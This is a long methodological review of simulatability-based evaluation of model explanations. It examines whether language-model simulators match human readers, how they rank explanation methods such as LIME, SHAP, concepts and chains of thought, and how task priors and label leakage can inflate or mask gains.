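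A match of 60% is also close to what two readers would reach if their errors were independent. Without explanations, people predicted GPT-4's answer correctly 61% of the time, and the weaker simulator was right on about 84% of the questions it attempted. With independent errors, they would both be right on 52% of questions and both wrong on 6%, for a match of 58%. With explanations, the expected match is about 60%. A good substitute should be misled by explanations on the same questions as people, and there is little sign of that here.

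The stronger simulator's figures are harder to trust. On contextualised questions with explanations, people were right 82% of the time, and the simulator was right about 83% of the time on the full set. Two readers this accurate on the same questions would both be right, and so agree, on at least 65% of them, but the reported match is 48%. Either the simulator did far worse on the questions that people saw, or there is an error in the table.

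### What readers did with the explanations

Hong and Roth describe four patterns in the reasons that participants gave for their predictions, using selected examples and no counts.

Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question. One participant read about programmes that provide free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and inferred that, by GPT-4's reasoning, few students are guaranteed lunch. When the new question was nearly the same as the original, participants assumed that GPT-4 would give the same answer again, so the explanation only confirmed what they already expected.

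Explanations helped less when the new question changed a condition that the explanation didn't discuss. After reading that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", a participant was unsure what GPT-4 would answer once the conditions changed. Explanations could also distract participants with details that sounded relevant but didn't settle the question. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a participant to predict that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

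These reasons may partly come from the guidelines, which suggested "same conditions → same answer" as a pattern that participants could use. The accuracy figures also fit this pattern. The explained models changed their answer on 35% to 40% of contextualised, lexical and scalar counterfactuals, and people scored 76% or more on these even without explanations. On the other four kinds of counterfactual, the models changed their answer about half the time, and people scored between 36% and 58%.

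The model simulators also tended to repeat the original answer, which Hong and Roth call anchoring. With GPT-4's explanations, the share of predictions that repeated it fell in 26 of 28 comparisons, usually by less than 10 percentage points. The drop was 20 to 30 points when GPT-4's original answer was wrong and a model had written the counterfactual.

Hong and Roth see this as a useful correction, but whether it is useful depends on what GPT-4 answered next. If an explanation reveals a false belief, a careful reader should often expect that belief to produce another wrong answer. A simulator that detects the error and switches to the correct answer will repeat the original answer less often, but it may not predict GPT-4's answers any better.

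The effect also did not appear when the stronger simulator read post-hoc explanations from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3. It repeated these models' wrong answers about as often as before, with changes between −0.03 and 0.04. The results for GPT-3.5's chains of thought don't show whether the effect is general, because six of the seven rows for the stronger simulator are identical to GPT-4's, probably through a copying error.

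### Confidence without accuracy

Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 when they saw explanations, although their accuracy barely changed. Some of the increase in confidence could come from seeing the same question a second time, since the phase with explanations always came last. A group that saw each question twice without an explanation would have shown the size of this effect.

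The model simulators also became more likely to commit to an answer. The scoring counted this as a gain in accuracy, whereas in people it appeared only as greater confidence.

Other studies found that explanations make people more confident, but they asked people whether an answer was correct, not what the model would answer next. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that longer explanations increased confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people more confident and more likely to rely on the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

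Explanations do not always raise people's confidence. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people made decisions with advice from an AI system. Their average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation, and 5.70 and 5.78 with two different kinds of explanation. Confidence was already high without an explanation, so explanations had less room to raise it than in Hong and Roth's experiment.

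### How people generalise from one answer to the next

People form expectations about a model even when it explains nothing. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how seeing a model answer one question changes a person's belief about whether it will get another right. They call this the human generalization function. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks.

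Most random pairs of questions caused no change in belief, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would. They then tested how well various models predicted whether people's beliefs changed. The score is the probability that a model ranks a pair that changed beliefs above one that did not, so guessing gives 0.5. BERT scored 0.81, GPT-4 0.64 and GPT-3.5 0.54. A simple formula that ignored the text of the questions scored 0.69, higher than GPT-4. It used only whether the first answer was correct and whether both questions came from the same task.

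The result shows that a capable model given a few examples can't be assumed to predict how people will generalise. It doesn't show that larger models are worse at predicting this, because the two models were not tested on equal terms. BERT trained on 18,480 of the judgments, while GPT-4 saw ten examples in its prompt. The researchers also used BERT's own predictions to choose the test pairs, taking the 1% it rated most likely to change beliefs and the 1% it rated least likely, which probably favoured BERT. Estimating GPT-4's probabilities from only five sampled answers may also have lowered its score.

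Newer models have trouble with a related task. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared how people and models changed their positions on a topic after reading comments. Demographic and personality traits had little effect on how people's positions changed, but agreeableness affected the changes simulated by Claude Opus 4.6, and ethnicity and education affected those simulated by GPT-5.2. This evidence about simulators is indirect because the beliefs were not about AI.

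People seem to generalise about models partly as they would about other people. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people treat an AI's failure on a task that is easy for humans as strong evidence that it performs badly overall, although it may not. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants carried expectations from one task to the next.

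People also expect a model to choose as they would. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had 300 people make economic choices and then paid them for accurate predictions of GPT-4o's choices in the same problems. In one problem, participants could give away part of 100 tokens. They gave 27 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49. The average prediction was only about a fifth of the way from the human average to GPT-4o's. In the other eight problems where people both chose and predicted, it was between 8% and 17% of the way. Someone who gave ten tokens more than average also tended to predict that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 more. People with more experience of models like GPT-4o did not predict better.

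These participants saw no explanations, but readers who do see one presumably bring the same expectations to it. If an explanation contains an elementary arithmetic mistake, a person may conclude that the model is generally bad at mathematics and predict errors on much harder questions. A model simulator may treat the mistake as isolated. If that is correct, the simulator would predict the model's answers more accurately than the person, but this difference would make it a worse substitute for a human reader.

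### Asking a model to imitate a person

One possible remedy is to ask the model simulator to predict as an ordinary person would. Hong and Roth did not do this, and experiments in which models imitate human subjects suggest that it would be difficult to get a model to predict this way.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) repeated four well-known experiments with simulated participants, varying the participants' names and titles. In three of the experiments, the largest models reproduced the main human findings. For example, 75 of 100 simulated participants obeyed orders to give electric shocks up to the maximum voltage, compared with 26 of 40 people in Stanley Milgram's original study.

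The fourth experiment asked for numerical estimates, such as the melting point of aluminium. People's estimates vary widely, but most participants simulated by ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave exactly the right number. On five questions from an earlier study of people, the middle half of the simulated estimates were all correct. Aher and colleagues call this *hyper-accuracy distortion*, and they suspect that training models to be truthful may cause it. Earlier and smaller models did not show it as strongly.

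Simulations still tend to be too knowledgeable and too rational when models have more information about the people they imitate. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested simulations built from extensive data about particular people, including their answers to cognitive tests. The simulations still tended to show perfect knowledge and to answer like someone with higher cognitive ability. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) found that adding surveys and interviews reduced other distortions by 46% to 64% but did not measurably reduce excessive rationality. Further training did not reduce it in economic games either.

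Models and people also differ in memory. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) concerns how people anticipate the next word as they read. Language models fit human reading data better as their own predictions improve, but only up to a point, and one suggested reason is that their memory for facts and the preceding text far exceeds a person's. A model simulator has the same advantage with a long chain of thought, because it can use a detail from the first paragraph that a person has forgotten by the last. It may also have learned facts that a person would have to look up, such as the depth of the Japan Trench in Chen and colleagues' example. A simulator told to answer like an ordinary reader would have to answer without using the depth, but the hyper-accuracy results suggest that it might use the figure anyway.

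## Do model simulators rank explanation methods as people do?

Researchers often use a simulator to find out which of several explanation methods works best. The simulator only has to rank the methods correctly, which it can do even if it often disagrees with people about individual counterfactuals. The studies with the most consistent rankings did not test people. In the few that did, large differences between methods usually appeared in both the simulator's results and people's, but small differences often did not.

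### Item agreement and ranking agreement

Suppose people and a model simulator read explanations from two methods, A and B, and predict the answers to 100 yes/no counterfactuals for each. Here are two invented outcomes:

| | People: A | People: B | Model: A | Model: B | Same prediction: A | Same prediction: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low item agreement | 60 right | 80 right | 60 right | 80 right | 52 | 68 |
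| High item agreement | 70 right | 74 right | 75 right | 69 right | 95 | 95 |

In the first row, people and the model make their errors independently. With method A, both are right on 0.6 × 0.6 of the questions and both are wrong on 0.4 × 0.4, so they match on 52%. That is barely above the 50% expected by chance, yet the model still ranks B first, as people do.

In the second row, the model differs from people on only five questions per method, but it is right on all five with A and wrong on all five with B, which reverses the ranking.

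High item agreement does guarantee the right ranking if the difference between the methods is large enough. The model's accuracy with a method can differ from people's by at most the share of questions on which their predictions differ. The ranking is therefore safe whenever:

human gap between A and B > disagreement with A + disagreement with B

If a simulator agrees with people on 95% of items for both methods, it must rank the methods as people do whenever the human scores differ by more than 10 points. At the 60% agreement that Hong and Roth measured on StrategyQA, the human scores would have to differ by more than 80 points, so item agreement guarantees almost nothing about the ranking, which has to be tested directly.

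A simulator that is 15 points more accurate than people with every explanation method will rank the methods in the same order as people do. The rankings can differ when the simulator's advantage varies between methods, for example because one kind of explanation misleads people but not the model.

### Trained agents compared with people

The clearest comparison with people used simulators that were not language models. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a separate machine-learning model, or agent, for each explanation method. In this approach, called SimEvals, each agent gets the information that a participant in a human study would see and learns from examples with correct answers.

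Chen, Johnson and colleagues tested the agent on three tasks. In the first, it had to predict a classifier's output, and the human results came from Hase and Bansal's study. In the second, it had to say whether the output would rise if one feature of the input increased. In the third, it had to detect whether the training data contained an error, such as missing ages filled in with the average age. For each of the last two tasks, the researchers recruited 80 people, 20 for each type of information. Participants answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions.

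The explanations came from established methods. LIME approximates the classifier near one input with a simpler model, SHAP divides a prediction among the input's features, and Anchors gives a rule that is enough to determine the prediction. A GAM is a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature.

| Task | Information | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
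| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Detect a data error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | No explanation | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The agent figures are for the largest amount of data in each experiment. The table allows 15 comparisons between two kinds of information on the same task. The agent and people agree on the order in 11, disagree in three, and the agent scores a tie in the other. The agent's two scores differ by less than five points in all three disagreements and by five points or more in all 11 agreements. The sample is small, and the human scores have margins of error of 5 to 12 points, so some of the agreements could be luck. But the pattern fits the advice of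 Chen, Johnson and colleagues to ignore small differences between agents.

The three disagreements are all on the second task, where the agent ranked SHAP, GAM and no explanation in the opposite order to people. This is probably noise, because people's scores for the three were not significantly different, and an agent with 16 training examples instead of 1,000 put them in the same order as people.

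SHAP may be a partial exception. People who saw SHAP scores were right 41.4% of the time (±6.1 points), which is worse than guessing if yes and no were equally common. A positive SHAP score doesn't necessarily mean that raising the feature would raise the output, but people may have read it that way despite the practice questions. An agent trained on the correct answers can learn to avoid this mistake. Its score measures how much useful information an explanation contains, which can be quite a lot even when the explanation is misleading.

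### People and GPT-4 both find no winner

In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark in which a language model, the simulator, predicts the answers of the model being explained, and they also tested people. Each question describes an unusual situation, such as a doctor with too few vaccine doses, and ends in a yes/no choice. The simulator receives ten similar questions with the explained model's answers and explanations, then estimates the probability that that model will answer yes to a new question that has no explanation.

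GPT-4 was the main simulator, and the explanations came from four methods. These were the explained model's own written reasons, similar questions with different answers, and two ways of listing influential words. None of them reliably helped. For the explained model that people were also tested on, GPT-4's average error was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 or 0.10 with them. (The error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities are exactly right.)

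For the human comparison, ten paid labellers worked 40 hours each on 1,848 prompts from five of the benchmark's twelve topics. Like the model simulators, they did not do clearly better overall with any of the four methods than without explanations. Mills and colleagues take this as evidence for the benchmark, but it is weak evidence that model simulators rank methods as people do, because a simulator that ignored every explanation would also have shown no improvement.

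When the explained model was a simple formula, a rough description of it reduced GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the formula's exact weights reduced it to 0.16. This shows that GPT-4 can rank a detailed explanation above a vague one, but people did not take this test.

People and GPT-4 differed on one topic, hiring decisions, where written reasons and lists of influential words helped people but not GPT-4. Without any explanation, GPT-4's error on this topic was only 0.02, its lowest on any topic for this explained model, so explanations could reduce it very little. When a simulator already predicts this well, its scores can't show whether an explanation is useful. Mills and colleagues similarly think the benchmark is more likely to miss a real benefit than to report a false one, because GPT-4 predicted better than people on almost every topic. They recommend using the benchmark to supplement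 human tests.

### Language models in place of study participants

In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) repeated a human study by Celar and Byrne (2023) with seven language models as participants. In the original study, an app judged whether a person was over the alcohol limit for driving or whether a chemical was safe. Participants saw either causal explanations, which gave the reason for the app's judgment, or counterfactual explanations, which described what would have changed it. They rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted the app's judgment in new cases and stated their confidence.

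Bombassei De Bona and colleagues distinguish *general alignment*, reaching the same conclusions as the human study, from *absolute alignment*, giving similar responses case by case. They tested general alignment on three statistical results for each of the three tasks, namely the effect of explanation type, the effect of topic familiarity, and the interaction between the two. The best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, each matched six of the nine results. Qwen matched all three on the prediction task, although its accuracy differed noticeably from people's, especially for the unfamiliar chemicals.

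The prediction result is encouraging for model simulators, but six matches out of nine is a modest score. If each match were a coin flip, a model would get at least six about a quarter of the time, and at least one of seven models usually would. The real chance of a lucky match is unknown and may be lower than 50%, since a match depended on both the statistical test and the direction of the difference. Only three of the nine results concern the explanation type alone. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues also note that the models may have seen the original study in training.

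*Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering* (Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues, 2024) used both people and language models to test four methods of explaining how a system answers questions about tables. The paper's own method, Plan-of-SQLs, splits a question into small steps, runs each step as a database command and highlights the table cells that the step used. It usually did best, whether people or models were the judges. When asked to predict the system's answer, people and models made the same prediction up to 90.59% of the time.

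This is the highest item agreement in any of these studies, but it does not show that the model would rank methods as people do. Even if agreement were this high for two methods, the model could reverse a human gap of up to 19 points between them. The task is also easier than counterfactual simulation, because the reader predicts the answer to the same question the explanation covers. A Plan-of-SQLs explanation follows the calculation to its last step, so a reader may find the answer in the final table. People and models would then agree simply because of label leakage. In counterfactual simulation, they would have to work out which steps still apply to a different question, and they might do this differently.

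### Predicting behaviour and rating explanations

Some of these studies also asked people and models to judge the explanations themselves. Nguyen and colleagues had them rank the four methods by clarity, coherence and usefulness, and Celar and Byrne's participants rated helpfulness. A model that reproduces such judgments can replace people in tests of which explanations they like. It may not show which explanations help people predict a model's outputs, since Chen and colleagues found that the precision of GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's explanations was almost unrelated to their plausibility.

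*Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Domnich, Välja and colleagues, 2025) studied only ratings. Counterfactual explanations tell a person what to change, such as their income, to get a different decision from an AI system. In an online survey, 206 people rated 30 such explanations on eight scales, including trust, feasibility and fairness. The researchers removed ten unreliable respondents, averaged the ratings for each explanation, and sorted the averages into low, medium and high.

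Without extra training, the best model put 63% of ratings in the right category, compared with about 33% for guessing. After training on 80% of the ratings, the best models reached 85%. This figure is somewhat inflated because ratings of the same explanation on different scales could appear in both the training and test data. The scales were mostly correlated, so a model that had learned that people found an explanation unsatisfying could predict that they also distrusted it. When Domnich and colleagues tested the models on six explanations that were not in the training data, the best result was 81% overall, but only 50% on trust.

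A score of 81% suggests that a trained model can estimate average opinion about explanations of this kind fairly well. But the researchers did not compare explanation methods or ask anyone to predict a system's behaviour. They propose using the trained model to compare methods in future, which would show the ones people are likely to prefer.

### Rankings that models share with each other

Two studies found consistent rankings across model simulators but tested no people. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to summarise a text classifier's internal activity as a set of concepts, each described by a few words. The simulator received these concepts and, in most runs, examples of the classifier's predictions. It then predicted the classifier's output for new texts.

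The accuracy scores are comparable only when everything else about an experiment is the same, so Poché, Jacovi and colleagues treated each experimental setting as a voter that ranks the methods by accuracy. They then ordered the methods by how many others each one beat or tied in these votes. They ran 24,560 settings with GPT-4o mini as the simulator, for about $7, and a smaller set with two Gemini models. All three simulators ranked non-negative matrix factorisation first. This method breaks activity down into parts that add up and never cancel out. Each Gemini model's ranking differed from GPT-4o mini's by a single swap between neighbouring methods.

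The voting makes rankings comparable, but it ignores the size of each win, so a method that is slightly better in most settings ranks above one that is much better in a few. The no-explanation baseline's rank was also unstable. With GPT-4o mini, it ranked last of seven on short biographies but second on IMDB film reviews. A simulator can therefore produce a stable ranking of methods without showing whether most of them are worth using.

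Poché, Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no actual proof" that people would rank the methods similarly. To support using language models, they cite Bombassei De Bona and colleagues' study as showing high correlations with human performance. But that study's main result was the six matches out of nine, and it tested a different kind of explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, a 2026 critique of this approach, argues that simulators can bypass the explanations.

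Hong and Roth's study of Wikipedia questions is a real example of low item agreement with the same ranking. They compared six types of explanation, using GPT-5-mini as the main simulator. Two were the explained model's own, a chain of thought and a post-hoc explanation. The other four were feature attributions, which name the parts of the passage that most influenced the answer. One attribution quoted the most influential sentence, another the most influential word, and a third both. For the fourth, a language model rewrote this evidence as a fluent sentence. As a check, Hong and Roth repeated the test for one explained model, Llama 3, with DeepSeek-R1 as the simulator:

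| Explanation | Gain, GPT-5-mini | Gain, DeepSeek-R1 | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 17.9 | 53% |
| Sentence | 16.9 | 3.9 | 29% |
| Sentence and word | 8.9 | 3.9 | 36% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 1.6 | 35% |
| Rewritten attribution | 1.7 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Word | −0.3 | −0.1 | 32% |

The gains are in percentage points. The two simulators rank all six types in the same order, although they usually make different predictions. Some of these differences are only in wording, because the answers are free text and had to match exactly to count as agreement. But with rewritten attributions, the simulators agreed only 17% of the time on whether the explained model would answer at all, mainly because DeepSeek-R1 predicted "no answer" much more often.

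Both simulators produce the same ranking, with the chain of thought clearly best and the single word clearly useless, but they differ on whether adding a word to the sentence does any harm. GPT-5-mini gained eight points more from the sentence alone than from the sentence with a word added, while for DeepSeek-R1 the difference was less than one answer in 1,204.

People might well agree with the simulators about the top and bottom of the ranking. A reader who learns only that the most important word was "Arthur" has little evidence to use. It is harder to guess how people would rank the methods in between. The rewritten attributions convey much the same evidence as the quoted ones in smoother prose. The simulators gained little from them, but people may find them easier to follow.

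Even when models act as the simulators, the ranking of explanation methods depends on the questions. On StrategyQA, Hong and Roth found almost identical gains from chains of thought and post-hoc explanations, whereas the gap here is about 20 points. A human study on one dataset would therefore not confirm a model's ranking on another.

### How much of the evidence involves people

Three of these studies compared language models directly with people on prediction, but none tested a full ranking under demanding conditions. Mills and colleagues found that no explanation method was best overall, so there was no winner for a simulator to identify. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues compared only two types of explanation, and Nguyen and colleagues used a task in which the explanation may reveal the answer. SimEvals has the most informative human results, but its agents learned each task from correct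 answers, whereas a prompted language model usually does not.

Far more of the evidence comes from models than from people, with more than 24,000 experimental settings in ConSim alone. Adding settings makes a model's ranking more precise but doesn't show whether people would rank the methods the same way. Testing a second model adds little if both have learned similar things from similar text. The evidence so far gives reasonable support for using a model simulator to pick out methods with a large advantage before testing them on people, but very little for using it to choose between two methods whose scores are a few points apart.

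## Can a model simulator score well without using the explanation?

A simulator that can do the explained model's task will often predict the model's answers correctly without an explanation. The background knowledge it relies on is its *task prior*. Simulation gain is meant to cancel the effect of this prior. But a simulator with a strong task prior may also make little use of the explanation, so a small gain may reflect the simulator more than the explanation.

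In September 2026, Poché and colleagues reported evidence from tests of text classifiers that a model simulator can score well without using the explanation. Their simulators mostly made the same predictions with and without explanations. When they hid the class names, which is the usual fix, an explanation scored well even though it contained nothing about how the classifier works.

### Six datasets and three kinds of explanation

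The study repeats and extends ConSim, the 2025 comparison of concept-based explanations. The explained models are six text classifiers, one per dataset. They sort biographies by profession, news articles by topic, film reviews by sentiment (two datasets) and other short texts by emotion (two datasets). In most runs, the simulator reads 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, then predicts the classifier's output on 20 new texts. The explanations cover the first 20 texts or the classifier as a whole, but never the new texts, because explanations of those could reveal the answers.

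Poché and colleagues first tried to reproduce the earlier results with new classifiers and a different simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B, and the concept methods ranked in broadly the same order. They then added two more families of explanation: attributions, which score each word's contribution to a prediction, and rationales, which justify the prediction in prose. A small language model wrote the rationales because the classifiers cannot generate text. Finally, they repeated the test on the top-ranked method from each family with three more simulators, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4.

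All the prompts describe the task and name the classes. They differ in what else they contain:

| Prompt | 20 texts with predictions | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | no | none |
| Examples | yes | none |
| Concepts | no | important concepts for each class |
| Concepts and examples | yes | important concepts for each class |
| Concepts, in detail | yes | the same, plus the concepts behind each prediction |
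| Attributions | yes | word scores for each prediction |
| Rationales | yes | a written reason for each prediction |

The first two prompts are baselines. The third is comparable with the first, and the other four with the second.

### How to score 0.7 from class names alone

The names-only prompt contains nothing about the classifier except its task. Simulators that saw only this prompt still scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

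That is more surprising than it may seem, because the classifier is wrong on half of the test texts. The researchers chose the texts this way so that knowing the correct labels would not be enough. A simulator that always gave the correct label would match the classifier on one half and miss on the other, for a score of 0.5. In general:

score = 0.5 × share of correct predictions matched + 0.5 × share of errors matched

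A simulator that matches all of the classifier's correct predictions must also match 40% of its errors to reach 0.7, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. If it matches only 90% of the correct predictions, it must match 50% of the errors.

A simulator can match the classifier's errors without having seen any of its predictions, probably because the classifier tends to fail on texts that are ambiguous or have a doubtful label. For example, a surgeon's biography that mostly describes running a clinic may look like a physician's to any reader. A simulator that simply classifies the text will then make the same mistake as the classifier, and the test will count this as a correct prediction of the classifier's output.

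On the IMDB film reviews, the simulators and the classifier made different errors. When the prompt gave only the class names, or the class names and the concepts, all four simulators gave the correct sentiment for more than 90% of the reviews. But under every prompt they matched the classifier on only 45% to 53% of them, which is about chance. So a simulator that does the task itself can score well or badly, depending on whether it shares the classifier's errors, and readers can't tell from the score alone that it ignored the explanation.

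People can also score near 0.7 before they see an explanation. Hase and Bansal balanced their data in the same way in 2020, to stop participants from succeeding by guessing the true label. Participants still averaged 69.7% when predicting a classifier's output on new inputs before they saw any explanations. If the classifier was wrong on exactly half of the items, participants must have correctly predicted its output on at least 39% of those. They had already studied 16 of the classifier's predictions, so they may have learned some patterns in its outputs.

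### Small gains and unchanged predictions

Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 averaged between about 0.64 and 0.68 with each prompt. Concepts generally raised scores by one to three points over the corresponding baseline. Attributions produced a statistically significant gain only for Qwen, and rationales produced none for any of the three. Llama's scores fell with every kind of explanation, and four of the five drops were statistically significant. This may be partly because Llama was the weakest of the four at matching the classifiers.

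Each average is taken over about 10,000 predictions, so even a gain of one or two points can be statistically significant but still too small to matter when choosing an explanation method.

The individual predictions also changed little. On average, any two prompts led to the same prediction on 77% to 90% of the texts, even when one was the names-only prompt. An explanation that changes 16 predictions in 100 and raises accuracy by two points may correct nine and make seven wrong.

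Poché and colleagues give two possible reasons for the small gains. The explanations may contain little information that the simulator lacks. Or they may contain helpful information that the simulator doesn't use, because classifying the text is easier than predicting what another model would do. They favour the second reason, which they call the shortcut hypothesis, but acknowledge that their results do not prove it.

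One of their comparisons shows how hard it is to separate the two. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's leading concept for dentists included "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another method's leading concept was a list of academic words, such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", which counted against dentists and in favour of physicians. The first looks far more sensible, yet Qwen's average score was 0.712 with both.

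This may mean that Qwen ignored the concepts. It may also mean that the sensible concept was as uninformative as the odd one, since anyone who knows what a dentist is already expects the word "teeth" in a dentist's biography. An explanation can improve predictions only where the classifier does something the reader would not expect, and neither list of words obviously describes such a case.

The clearest gains came on GoEmotions, where the simulators had to tell apart anger, annoyance and neutrality, or admiration, approval and caring. These labels overlap so much that the classifier has an F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false detections, of only 0.541 out of 1. Without explanations, the simulators also did worse on these texts than on the others. They may have relied more on the explanations because they were less sure of their own answers. They also had more wrong predictions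 to correct, which would produce larger gains even if they used every explanation in the same way.

Telling Qwen explicitly to reproduce the classifier's output did not help either, and generally lowered its scores. One possible reason, which the study did not test, is that a simulator already matches the errors it shares with the classifier when it classifies the texts itself. Guessing where the classifier went wrong may lose some of these matches and also make some correct predictions wrong.

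None of these simulators had more than 15 billion parameters, and none reasoned before answering. A larger model, or one that reasons, might better distinguish its own answer from the classifier's. But it would probably also have a stronger task prior, so the gains could grow or shrink. The datasets are also well known, and the simulators were very likely trained on similar texts and labels.

### How a strong prior hides a good explanation

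A small gain can also occur when a simulator does use the explanation. *FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) showed this by giving simulators the explained model's predicted answer in place of an explanation. Nothing could be more helpful for predicting that answer, so the gain should be as large as possible.

On a dataset where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, a simulator pretrained on general text gained only 9 percentage points, while one of the same design without pretraining gained 55. The pretrained simulator could already predict most of the answers from the sentences, so even being told the answer could not help it much. The difference was smaller on two versions of a commonsense dataset, where the pretrained simulator gained 19 and 22 points and the other gained 24 and 23.

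A gain of a few points can therefore be a large part of the possible improvement. This is one reason to report the gain as a share of the possible improvement, as Mayne and colleagues do, especially since their stronger simulators gained less. This puts simulators with different starting points on a common scale, but it doesn't show whether a simulator ignored the explanation.

Chan and colleagues recommend simulators without general pretraining because their scores depend more on the explanation and less on outside knowledge. Such simulators suit tests of whether an explanation is consistent with an answer, but they lack the background knowledge needed to predict what people would do. A person who reads that a patient has a fever already knows what a fever can mean, whereas a network without pretraining has to learn this from the examples in one dataset.

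### Hiding the names of the classes

ConSim had already reported the shortcut in 2025. When its simulator, GPT-4o mini, saw the real class names, explanations made no significant difference to its scores. ConSim therefore added prompts that replaced the class names with neutral labels, such as "Class_0" for "Surgeon". A simulator may still recognise a surgeon's biography, but it can learn which label stands for surgeons only from the examples and explanations. With the names hidden, explanations clearly raised the scores.

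Poché and colleagues tested this repair with a deliberately empty explanation, which they call *classes-as-concepts*. It uses the class name as the concept, so it explains the prediction "surgeon" by the concept "surgeon". With real class names this is redundant, and Qwen's average score differed by only 0.002 from its score without explanations. When the names are hidden, the same explanation reveals that Class_0 means surgeon. It then beat every real method, with an average lead of 0.022 over the best of them and 0.138 over no explanation.

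When the profession names are hidden, a simulator can do well only if it has a mapping from the labels to the professions. To predict the classifier's own peculiarities, it also needs information about where the classifier departs from the correct answers. Classes-as-concepts supplies only the mapping, but that is enough for the simulator to do well again by classifying the texts itself.

The two leads also imply that the best real method gained about 0.138 − 0.022 = 0.116 over no explanation, or 84% of what the key gained by itself. Some of this gain may come from real information about the classifier, but some could come from revealing what the labels mean. A concept with words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S." may do both, since it also shows which label stands for dentists, and the score does not separate the two effects. Removing the class names from the explanations would not solve the problem,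 because synonyms and descriptions would still reveal the classes. The researchers therefore want every anonymised test to include a baseline like theirs.

Chan and colleagues had earlier asked five annotators to answer 50 commonsense questions, once in plain English and once in a cipher that replaces every letter with the next one in the alphabet, so "hello" becomes "ifmmp". For the cipher version, the annotators first had to learn from examples. The explained model's predicted answer again served as the best possible explanation. It improved people's predictions by 52 percentage points in English and by 72 in cipher. Without an explanation, their confidence was 2.9 on a four-point scale in English and 1.1 in cipher.

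The sample is tiny, and results in plain English varied widely. Still, the confidence ratings suggest that the cipher kept people from using what they knew. The cipher would also make most real explanations useless, since a reader who cannot connect "teeth" with dentists cannot follow an explanation that depends on the connection. Both the cipher and the neutral labels make it harder to do the task from prior knowledge, but they also turn it into a task that no user of an explanation would face.

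### Adjusting the score for leakage

An older method corrects the score instead of changing the text. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* introduced it in 2020 to deal with label leakage. While training their simulator, T5, the researchers randomly left out either the question or the explanation so that the model would learn to use both.

The simulator then predicts each answer three times: from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, the item goes into the leaking group. Otherwise it goes into the non-leaking group. The gain in each group is the accuracy with both minus the accuracy with the question alone, and the final score gives the groups equal weight:

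leakage-adjusted score = (gain in leaking group + gain in non-leaking group) ÷ 2

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Group | Items | Question alone | Question and explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 75% | 100% | 25 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 70% | 60% | −10 points |

The ordinary gain is 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 10 = 18 points, and the adjusted score is (25 − 10) ÷ 2 = 7.5 points. The adjusted score is much lower because explanations that don't state the answer mislead the simulator, and the adjustment gives them the same weight as the larger group that leaks it.

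On a set of commonsense multiple-choice questions, the correction reversed the ranking of human explanations and one model's explanations. The simulator predicted 92.3% of the model's answers when given the model's explanations, and 90.1% of human answers when given human explanations. After the correction, the human explanations scored 14.7 points and the model's scored −1.3, which is not significantly different from zero.

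However, this method would not catch the flaw in the anonymised tests. It checks for leakage by testing whether a simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone. Knowing that Class_0 means surgeon doesn't help a simulator that cannot see the biography, so classes-as-concepts would pass as non-leaking. Classes-as-concepts helps only when combined with the text, as a good explanation should.

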